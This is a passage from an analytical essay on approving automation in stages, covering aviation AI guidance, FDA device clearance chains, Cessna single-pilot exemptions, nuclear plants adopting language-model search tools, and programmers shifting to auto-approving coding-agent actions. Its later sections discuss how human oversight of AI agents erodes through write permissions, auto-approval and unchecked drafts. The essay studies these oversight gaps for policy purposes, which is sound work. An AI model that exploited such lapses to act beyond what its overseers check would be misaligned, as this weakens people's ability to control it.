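| Level | EASA's guidance | Proposed rules | First approvals, as industry forecast them in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | December 2021 | November 2025 | 2025 |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Draft in February 2023, final version in March 2024 | November 2025 | 2035 |
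| 3: advanced automation | Draft in June 2026 | None yet | 2035 for systems that a person can override, 2050 or later for the rest |

EASA drafted its Level 2 guidance before it had a record of Level 1 systems in service. According to its 2023 roadmap, the first Level 1 systems, for small aircraft, were still going through certification at the time. The guidance papers drew on research, early certification projects and comments from industry.

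As Volokh's account would predict, the guidance makes the next step easier, because developers no longer have to guess what the regulator will want. But it does not oblige EASA to approve anything. The 2023 roadmap listed solo cruising (eMCO) and single-pilot flight as uses of Level 2 in airliners. EASA finished the Level 2 guidance in 2024, yet a year later it declined to go ahead with eMCO.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They cover assistance and teaming, and deal with AI assurance (evidence that a system does its job reliably), human factors and ethics. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency also wanted to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The rules respond to the European Union's AI Act, but EASA also wants them to allow the "potential seamless deployment"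 of AI in other areas of aviation later.

The proposal also sets limits. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it was "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", which restricts how much harm a failure could do. It also ruled out safety-related systems that keep learning while in use. Engineers would have to retrain the software offline and document each update. The word "initially" suggests that EASA expects to relax the limit on criticality.

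In the same article, the European pilots' association, the ECA, objected to any rules that could be read as giving AI "operational authority, even limited", in safety-critical work. The proposal seems to give AI such authority, because EASA's Level 2 includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. Ordinary autopilots have long had some authority of this kind, so the ECA's objection is partly to AI itself. It argues that nobody can properly certify a system without being able to follow its reasoning.

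Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the general rules for 2027 and the rules for the last areas, such as aerodromes, for 2028.

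In June 2026 EASA released its draft guidance on Level 3, which the roadmap had promised for 2025, and took comments until 12 August. EASA said that these systems could lead to operations in which the human user is "either remotely present, or not present". It was consulting on operations that might have no human user present before it had settled its rules for systems that only assist.

EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that the evidence for an AI tool should depend partly on how far people rely on it. A tool may need no formal qualification if staff independently verify everything it produces, but it needs qualification if they use its output without verification. By this standard, if an engineer gradually stops checking a tool, the regulator should require more evidence even though the software is the same. Such a change is hard to detect because a company can describe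 its checks accurately when it applies and let them lapse afterwards, so the principle works only if somebody keeps measuring them.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from existing aviation rules and departs from them only where they prove inadequate. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and apply what it learns to broader ones. Like EASA, it distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that keeps learning in operation.

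EASA describes humans and AI working in teams and gives a virtual co-pilot as an example, while the FAA treats AI as a tool. The FAA holds that AI cannot be a co-pilot because calling it one makes it unclear who is responsible. In the FAA's view, when a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the machine's designer. A manufacturer that wanted to replace a pilot would therefore have to accept more of the blame for accidents.

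The FAA's roadmap also shows that AI can enter a safety-critical system without gaining authority. Engineers designed the logic of the collision-warning system TCAS around particular scenarios. For its successor, ACAS X, they used machine learning to develop models that weigh the risks. This changed how the computer chooses between "climb" and "descend", but did not by itself give the computer more control of the aircraft.

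Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes the FAA as building from concrete examples instead of trying to regulate every possibility in advance. Both this approach and EASA's could contribute to a slippery slope. EASA's published levels let people see where adoption is heading and oppose it early, but they may also make Level 3 look like an agreed goal. The FAA commits to less, but each approval can become the model for the next, which is how Rizzo and Whitman expect rules to drift. Too few AI systems have been through either agency to show which approach leads further.

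### Medical devices approved by comparison

American medical device law builds comparison with the past into the approval itself. Most devices of moderate risk reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer chooses a predicate device, meaning one already legally on the US market, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The FDA applies two tests:

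- The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
- It must either have the same technological characteristics or be at least as safe and effective despite the differences, and those differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

A company can often pass these tests without a clinical trial. Over 90% of the AI devices on the FDA's list came through this procedure.

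Once the FDA has cleared a device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate, and small differences can add up. Suppose the first device in a chain finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and the FDA treats a loss of up to two as equivalent. The second device could find 88, the third 86, and the sixth only 80, although each passed a comparison with its predecessor. If the FDA compared every device with the first, a device that found fewer than 88 would not pass. Real chains are unlikely to decline so steadily, because manufacturers want to advertise improvements. A gradual change in design or purpose is more plausible.

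DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR metal hip joints in 2010 because too many patients needed them replaced. The FDA had cleared the American version without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced its chain of predecessors through 95 devices and more than five decades. The predecessors included metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

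Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) did similar research on AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device with no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. Evidence that an earlier device performed one task well may therefore be of little use in judging its descendant. The researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI, so their findings are more a reason for concern than evidence of harm.

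Later figures are less reassuring, though they do not isolate chains as the cause. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, and that about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical testing. A recall can concern a minor software fault, so these numbers do not measure how many patients were harmed.

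In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) procedure because comparing a new device with an older one does not establish that the new one is safe and effective. It did not suggest that cleared devices were generally dangerous. The FDA kept the procedure, and its defenders can point out that requiring a trial for every small change would delay useful changes as well as harmful ones.

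Comparing a new product with an existing one works better for bringing more products to the same level of autonomy than for raising that level. Software that makes a diagnosis alone has a different intended use from software that marks an image for a doctor, so the older product is not a suitable predicate (the device used for comparison). IDx-DR, the first autonomous eye-screening device, went through a separate procedure for new kinds of device. This made it easier for others to follow, because its competitor EyeArt could then use IDx-DR as a predicate.

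Regulators can also simplify the whole approval procedure after a technology has been in use for a long time. The FDA originally required its most demanding form of approval for CAD in mammography, but in 2020 it moved such software to the less demanding 510(k) procedure. CAD therefore made approval easier for its successors, even though its use had provided little evidence that they would work.

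### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI medical devices may want to retrain their software several times a year, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes in advance so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

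The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. It might plan to retrain a program on data from more patients or adapt it to another scanner. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If an update fails the agreed test, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

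These plans remove a check before each update, but they let the FDA consider a series of updates together. Under the ordinary procedure, a reviewer might see only the latest one. The device should stay within its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn an assistant for radiologists into a system that reads scans alone.

Congress also prevented the plans from lengthening predicate chains unnoticed. If a later device uses one of these products as its predicate, the FDA must compare it with the version the agency originally reviewed, not one the company has since changed. In the cancer example, the FDA would compare the later device with the one that found 90. This protection applies only to changes made under a plan. Once the FDA has cleared the later device, that device can become a predicate itself.

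### Forty years of exemptions for Cessna jets

The Cessna case concerned crew size, not AI, but it is still useful because the FAA allowed a step partly to learn from it and had to decide four decades later what it had learned.

The Citation 500 series is a family of small business jets. The FAA certified some versions under its rules for small aircraft, and one pilot can fly these if they carry certain extra equipment. It certified others, which weigh more than 12,500 pounds (5,670 kg), under the stricter rules used for airliners, and these versions require two pilots.

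In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna an exemption that let one pilot fly the heavier versions of its aircraft under certain conditions. Some commenters on the request were worried about safety. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency replied that no data specifically showed that one pilot in the lighter versions was less safe than two in the heavier ones. It expected the exemption to save operators money, give them more flexibility, and provide data to help the agency decide whether a general rule was needed.

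No general permission had followed by 2026, and the heavier jets still needed an exemption. Exemptions had spread from the manufacturer to companies that train pilots. A training company with an exemption could teach and test a pilot, then sign the pilot's logbook to permit solo flights. The pilot needed the exemption, but the training company held it and had no part in what the pilot did afterwards.

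The FAA began a detailed review in 2024, after learning that some companies were training pilots under exemptions that belonged to others. It found incomplete records, training in simulators that the exemptions' conditions did not allow, and improper tests by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Thirteen of the 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider lost their exemptions or failed to get an extension, for breaking the conditions or not answering the FAA's questions.

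The agency also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that, among Citations flown by one pilot, the heavier ones had about twice the accident rate of the lighter ones. It cited a crash in May 2025 that killed six people aboard and injured eight on the ground. The pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. A second crash, in December 2025 at Statesville, North Carolina, killed seven people on a Citation that lacked a qualified second pilot. Investigators had not determined the cause of either crash.

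The accident rate is weaker evidence than it seems because the FAA divided the number of accidents by the number of aircraft, not by hours flown. Suppose 100 heavier jets had four accidents in a year and 100 lighter jets had two. The heavier jets' rate per aircraft is double. But if each lighter jet flew 200 hours and each heavier jet flew 400, the rates per hour are the same. If each heavier jet flew only 100 hours, the heavier jets' rate per hour is four times as high. Dividing by the number of aircraft could therefore overstate or understate the heavier jets' danger.

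The comparison also cannot show what a second pilot would have prevented, since both groups flew with only one. The difference could come from the aircraft's age, handling or equipment, or from the poor training that the FAA had uncovered. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later made a more relevant comparison. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports him saying that the exempted flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights. The notice had compared them with other single-pilot flights, so the FAA still needed to explain how it had reached his figure.

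An exemption must provide an equal level of safety or at least not reduce safety, so Bedford did not have to prove that flying alone was dangerous. The FAA concluded that these exemptions met neither condition. In 1984 the agency had treated a lack of evidence of harm as a reason to grant the exemption, but in 2026 it required evidence that the exemption was safe.

The FAA published its notice on 25 September 2026, and the policy took effect four days later. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported objections from the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and an association of Citation pilots. They complained that the FAA had not notified operators directly, and the pilots' association requested the agency's data. They later asked the FAA to suspend the decision. Industry groups called the decision "all-or-nothing" because it punished pilots who had followed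 the conditions along with those who had not.

That complaint has some merit, but the structure of the exemptions made it hard to tell the two groups apart. Because some records had been falsified, a signed logbook was no longer good evidence that a pilot had passed a proper test.

In October Bedford conceded that "maybe we could have done better working with industry". The NBAA proposed additional training and a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval of a modification to an aircraft. Ryan (2026) reports in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that Bedford thought the idea deserved further examination but announced no change of policy. Because this approach would change the aircraft as well as the pilot's training, the FAA could inspect the equipment meant to make up for the missing pilot.

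### What makes a limit hold

A written minimum crew, such as the rule requiring two pilots on large airliners, is hard to erode gradually. But the strength of a precise limit depends on how hard it is to waive. The Citation rule was just as precise, but the FAA could grant exceptions to it. Utah's ban on unlicensed medical practice was also clear, but a state office agreed not to enforce it against prescription software.

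The burden of proof mattered for the Citation, as it had in the disputes over airline crews. A regulator could assign the burden when it first allows a trial, by stating what result would justify continuing and that an unclear result would not be enough. Otherwise people who have bought aircraft or dismissed staff will argue that critics should have to prove harm.

An organised profession can defend a limit on automation if its members benefit from that limit. Airline pilots have campaigned to keep a second pilot in the cockpit, and anaesthesiologists helped restrict the sedation machine Sedasys. Organised Citation pilots opposed such limits because many owners wanted to fly their own jets without hiring another pilot. Patients who use insulin pumps also pressed for more automation. Professional opposition is a poor guide to whether a step is dangerous, but it ensures that an expert reads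 the proposal.

A permission without an expiry date continues until a regulator finds the time and evidence to end it. An expiry date requires the holder to ask for an extension or lose the permission. This helped the FAA in 2024, since it could refuse extensions. But exemptions had continued for forty years before the agency examined compliance in depth, and the FAA admitted that pilots probably would not know when their training company's exemption had ended. An expiry date needs a serious review behind it, and the people using the permission need to know when it ends.

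That review would have been easier if the FAA had required every pilot who used the exemption to report hours flown alone and any incidents. The FAA had hoped in 1984 to collect data, but in 2026 it had to count aircraft and make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard. Reports also need to have consequences, so it matters that Utah set no minimum rate at which Doctronic had to agree with physicians.

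These conditions work best together, and the Citation exemptions had only some of them. Air carriers' exemptions are stronger in one respect because, as the FAA pointed out, the carrier remains responsible for its pilots, so they cannot carry on by themselves if it loses the exemption. A hospital that deploys AI is in a similar position to the carrier. A company that sells a medical app directly to patients may be closer to the training provider, because it has little control over how they later use the app.

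### Learning in stages and losing sight of the total

The best argument for approving automation in stages is that some faults appear only in use. If regulators refused every system until they understood its full consequences, they would never get the evidence they needed. Starting with low-risk uses limits the harm from unexpected faults, and a regulator that has seen one system fail can set better conditions for the next.

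Twin-engined airliners show how well this can work. American rules from 1953 kept them within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began allowing 120 minutes, and in 1988 it set conditions for 180. An airline normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes first, and the engines had to meet a stricter standard. The target for engine shutdowns in flight fell from about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours to about 0.02. If failures are independent, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the longest permitted diversion is roughly

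120 minutes: 2 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

180 minutes: 3 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

The permitted distance grew by half, while the calculated risk on a diversion fell by 40 per cent. The first step helped bring about the second, as critics of such steps would predict, but the FAA asked for better evidence each time. Twin-engined jets now fly most long ocean routes and have a very good safety record.

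The case against judging steps one at a time is strongest when nobody examines their combined effect. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, a descendant of the 737 it had certified in 1967, as a change to the existing design. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal part of the tail. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move it at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the approval did not know about the increase. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and airlines' pilots had not been told the software existed. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

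An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the approval in 2019. It recommended that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, instead of mainly the part that changed. In its 2026 plan, EASA added a task to amend the European rule on changed products.

Under staged approval, a regulator could review a system after a set number of changes or years, comparing it with the version first approved and asking whether the current version would be approved as a new application. The review would take time and money, and manufacturers would object to reopening settled decisions. It would also have to cover how people use the system, because manufacturers will not file an application when users stop checking its output.

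## Does general-purpose AI move from advice to action faster than older automation?

To make an autopilot or insulin pump do more, a manufacturer has to build a new one, which a regulator can inspect. The owner of a language model, software that reads and writes text, may only have to change a setting to let it act on its own advice. Programmers have made that change within months of starting to use language models. American nuclear plants have also adopted them quickly, but mainly to find documents, and people still make every decision about the reactor.

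### One model, several jobs

Engineers designed most older automation for a single task. The collision-warning system TCAS can work out whether an aircraft should climb or descend, but it could not move the controls until Airbus designed and certified a link to the autopilot. Software that marks mammograms can't prescribe a drug. Each new task took years of design and testing, and usually required a new approval.

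A general-purpose model can search, recommend or act, depending on the program around it. The model only produces text, but the program treats some of that text as commands. If the model writes a command to open a file, the program opens the file and returns its contents as text, and the model writes its next command. Developers call each command a tool call and a model that works this way an agent. The table shows how a power plant could give one model more to do without retraining it.

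| What the model does | What the plant has to add |
|---|---|
| Finds the procedure for a faulty valve | Permission to read documents |
| Suggests why the valve failed | Permission to read maintenance and sensor records |
| Orders a repair | Permission to write in the work-order system |
| Closes the valve | A connection to the plant's controls |

Short of letting an AI system operate the controls, the biggest change in its authority is from read access to write access. *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, treats reading and writing as different concerns and advises managers to ask what an agent can do and on whose behalf.

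*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and that autonomy need not increase as models become more capable. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score the program around a model, without running it, by how much the agent could affect and how much oversight it has. A regulator could use a method like this to check a developer's choices, for example by noticing that a search tool had gained write permission.

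General-purpose models also weaken one part of the slippery-slope argument. If a plant can buy an agent without having used a search tool first, refusing the search tool does less to prevent the plant from adopting an agent. Using the search tool can still make an agent easier to adopt, since engineers have already connected the tool to the plant's records and staff have learned to use it.

### What slows the change in hazardous work

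A language model's behaviour is hard to verify because nobody can list every case in advance, as with software that looks for obstacles on a railway, and because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Yavuz Arik, a consultant with the American Nuclear Society, told the Washington Examiner (*Nuclear is being deployed to support AI*, 2024) that the industry can't trust AI to flag when it is working from wrong data.

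Accepted tests were also scarce when Diablo Canyon began using AI. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said there were few agreed standards. American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reported that Diablo Canyon's supplier was working on tests with a government laboratory after selling the plant its software.

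Liability gives nuclear plant owners another reason for caution. An owner answers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the plant's safety, even if another company wrote the software. American law also requires owners to carry insurance that covers the public's claims after a nuclear accident, even if a supplier caused it. An owner who lets a model act therefore takes on much of the risk of the model's mistakes.

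The controls themselves are the strongest barrier. American plants keep safety and control systems apart from office computers, often with devices that let data flow out but not in. Changing an office tool's permissions can't get a command past such a device. Many controls are also analogue. In January 2026 the NRC approved new digital safety controls for Constellation Energy's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania (American Nuclear Society, 2026). Constellation had applied in 2022, so approval took more than three years. Digital controls might be easier to connect to AI one day, but the approval does not allow such a connection.

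Federal rules also let only licensed operators handle a reactor's controls. This limit, like the rule requiring two pilots on a large airliner, does not depend on how well a machine performs.

### Diablo Canyon and the rest of the fleet

PG&E expanded the use of Neutron, its search tool, as planned. According to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026), the company introduced it in phases from July 2025, with training, and all 1,300 workers had access by the autumn. The tool now covers operating and maintenance procedures, past design changes, and state and federal requirements. The plant has more than 9,000 procedures, and workers previously had to search six separate systems.

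PG&E's Maureen Zawalick gave the example of a faulty safety valve. A team of 12 would once have needed about 180 days to collect the documents for the investigation, and with Neutron a team of the same size could do it in 40. If all 12 had searched full time, the saving would be about 100 working days each, or

12 × 100 × 8 = 9,600 hours

That is almost two-thirds of the 15,000 hours that Zawalick had estimated the whole plant spent on searches in a year, so the figures probably cover the total time from start to finish, including time people spent on other work. They come from the company and cover one case, but even a much smaller saving would explain why other plants wanted the software.

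The plant's independent safety committee is still monitoring the tool. Its consultant Richard McWhorter saw a demonstration in December 2025 and reported that PG&E's approach kept "the human in the role of decision maker" and had workers validate what the software found. KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026) says he found no significant safety concerns in the plans, but advised the committee to review them frequently because the technology could affect safety. Frequent review suits software whose tasks can change between visits.

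In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, the company behind Neutron, offered the whole American industry a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). It answers questions about regulations and technical guidance and finds reports of similar problems at other plants. World Nuclear News reported that plants had tried it for six months, including plants run by Constellation, which operates 21 reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article reporting that, by October, suppliers had offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors that year and most had accepted. Nuclearn, a rival supplier, counted more than 65 American partners, although not all run plants.

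Most of the fleet had accepted AI within two years of PG&E's announcement, though "accepted" could mean anything from daily use to a trial by a few employees. Airlines adopted Airbus's automatic response to TCAS much more slowly, but a search tool is much easier to approve than a function that flies an aircraft.

Diablo Canyon seems to have contributed to this spread. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon improved its models after watching the plant's staff at work. But Nuclearn has dozens of customers, which suggests that similar tools would have spread anyway.

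### From finding a document to diagnosing a fault

IEEE Spectrum reported that neither company's language models "go anywhere near power plant operations." The models have no role in controlling the reactor, but they do help people whose decisions affect the equipment. Neutron retrieves operating procedures, and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes AI that helps staff review inspection data during a maintenance shutdown, when a delay can hold up the whole plant. AI is also coming closer to the control room through training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and a simulator company are adding it to the simulators operators practise on.

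Atomic Canyon's next product, a troubleshooting assistant, would go beyond finding documents. The company planned to begin a restricted trial by the end of 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant will suggest which part of a machine may have failed and guide staff through the problem step by step. Engineers will be able to check each suggestion against the plant's records before acting on it.

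This would move the software from EASA's Level 1A to Level 1B, across the boundary where Onnasch's team found that people's performance fell most sharply after a failure. Links to the records may help less than they appear to. An engineer can use a link to confirm that the software reported a manual's contents accurately, but not that it chose the right manual or that the pump has the fault described there.

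If the trial starts on time, Atomic Canyon will have gone from regular use of a search tool at one plant to testing a diagnostic tool in about 16 months. The company can move this fast because the diagnostic tool uses the same platform and library. It also seems to have planned a tool like this before NIVA went on general sale. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a March presentation from the industry's research institute, listed "decision support" among the project's aims. The slides also warned that every screenshot showed unverified output.

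People in the industry disagree about how far this will go, partly because they mean different things by "operations". Katya Le Blanc, a human factors scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told the Washington Examiner that using AI in operations would be a "natural progression", giving scheduling as an example. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee, said the industry would not let AI "take control". Both could be right, since software that schedules maintenance does not run the reactor. In 2025, Atomic Canyon's Trey Lauderdale did not want AI running his plant "right now". He now rules out more. In October 2026 the Chinese site ITHome, relaying the IEEE Spectrum report, said he expected AI to make no operating decisions in the short or long term.

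Automatic control of reactors is developing separately from these assistants. In September 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically, the first such experiment in the United States. The reactor produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, a tiny fraction of a power plant's output, so a mistake there would do far less harm.

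*Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes a bolder plan from the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a system meant to use AI throughout a reactor's life, including to control it. The system has only been announced so far, and Zaremba notes that the opacity of current language models conflicts with the openness that nuclear safety requires. Neither project depends on American plants first using AI to find documents.

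### What the NRC has said

The NRC has mostly relied on its existing rules. Its 2024 study of those rules covered more than 500 guides, and the NRC still describes the framework as generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clearer guidance. The agency's summary of its work, last reviewed in November 2026, lists research, workshops and cooperation with other countries, but no new rule on how plants may use AI. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" on its web pages, a change that NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes to an executive order of September 2026. The new name does not mean that plants have more powerful technology.

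One gap, which the NRC called "implied manual actions" in slides from September 2025, is that some rules assume a person will do a job because nobody imagined anything else when the agency wrote them. Such rules can limit automation without anyone having decided that they should. Nuclear Engineering International gives a similar example from radiation safety, where the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks, while companies may have commercial reasons to give some of that work to language models. When the NRC clarifies such a rule, it will have to choose between requiring a person and allowing software, and either choice could look like a minor edit.

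A long-standing NRC rule also lets a plant make a change without prior approval if its own engineers find that the change passes several tests, including that it would not increase the chance of an accident more than minimally. This saves the agency from reviewing thousands of trivial changes, but it also means that outsiders are less likely to examine a new permission in an office system than a new connection to the reactor's controls.

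In its yearly assessment, the NRC found that Diablo Canyon operated safely in 2025 and kept it under normal oversight. This is weak evidence about Neutron, which staff used regularly for only five months of that year.

### How programmers give up approving each action

Programmers have gone much further than nuclear engineers in letting AI act. The best measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used automated analysis of how people work with the company's agents. One of these, Claude Code, writes and runs software. By default, the user must approve each action, but can choose to approve everything automatically. In the table, a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

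| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

When people stop approving each action, they move from deciding what the agent does to supervising it. They can do this without a new product or a regulator's involvement. The shift can also happen fast. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users reached 750 sessions within five months.

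Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise, since they interrupt more often, and that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That is plausible but hard to confirm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing information or a correction, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured what share of the agent's mistakes people caught. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

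People who like the agent are more likely to reach their 750th session, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from cautious users leaving rather than from users becoming less cautious.

Other results suggest that experience does matter. Most turns lasted under a minute, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks or steady product improvements could each explain the smooth rise. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so checking less may have been reasonable in their case.

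Fatigue is another possible reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people supervise agents depends on risk, trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. It warns that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired, and that a product should not treat those clicks as a preference. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative they tended to offer to constant requests was letting other AI software screen the actions. Most of the agents gave users continuing control, so users could often take back a permission they regretted, which is easier than reversing a railway's decision to dismiss its drivers.

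Developers also keep some checks where mistakes would be serious. The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the team behind Claude Code still reviewed critical changes by hand but relied increasingly on automated review for less central parts of the product.

### From software to hazardous work

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 tool calls that other companies' products had made through its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed it later.

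People were involved in 67 per cent of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on simple ones. Approving every action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. A hospital or power plant that gave an agent long tasks would face the same pressure, even if its staff were more careful than programmers.

Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo because a programmer can test a change on a copy and restore the old version if it fails. Workers in dangerous places have good reason to keep approving each action for longer, since some of their mistakes, such as a wrong injection, can't be undone. In Anthropic's data, few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records, for instance, scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored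 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

Programmers may also be better than most people at supervising agents. They can often check an agent's work by running the code, and they see agents fail often enough to stay alert. A control-room operator whose agent failed once a year would not.

### Drafts that become decisions

A drafting tool used in hospitals can gain influence while its permissions stay the same. Since 2023 some American hospitals have used language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor edits and sends. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox in which four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, so the software had in effect written those replies alone.

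The same kind of product has also gained tasks. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, announced in March 2025, turns a consultation into the doctor's notes. It can also prepare orders from what the doctor says, though the doctor still has to approve them. Preparing orders is a small addition for software that can already interpret the conversation, whereas an older dictation program would have needed a new component. If doctors approve orders as readily as Biro's participants sent messages, the approval requirement will prevent fewer mistakes than it seems to.

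The use of generative AI in electricity grids is at an earlier stage. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, generative AI software that reads reports of power plant and transmission outages for its engineers. MIT Technology Review reported that such software might later make some decisions by itself. It would need access to other systems before it could instruct a power plant to change its output.

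Utah's prescription software has gone further than any of these, since it can send a renewal to a pharmacy. The company could have changed the software in an afternoon to remove the physicians' advance check, but its agreement with the state did not allow that.
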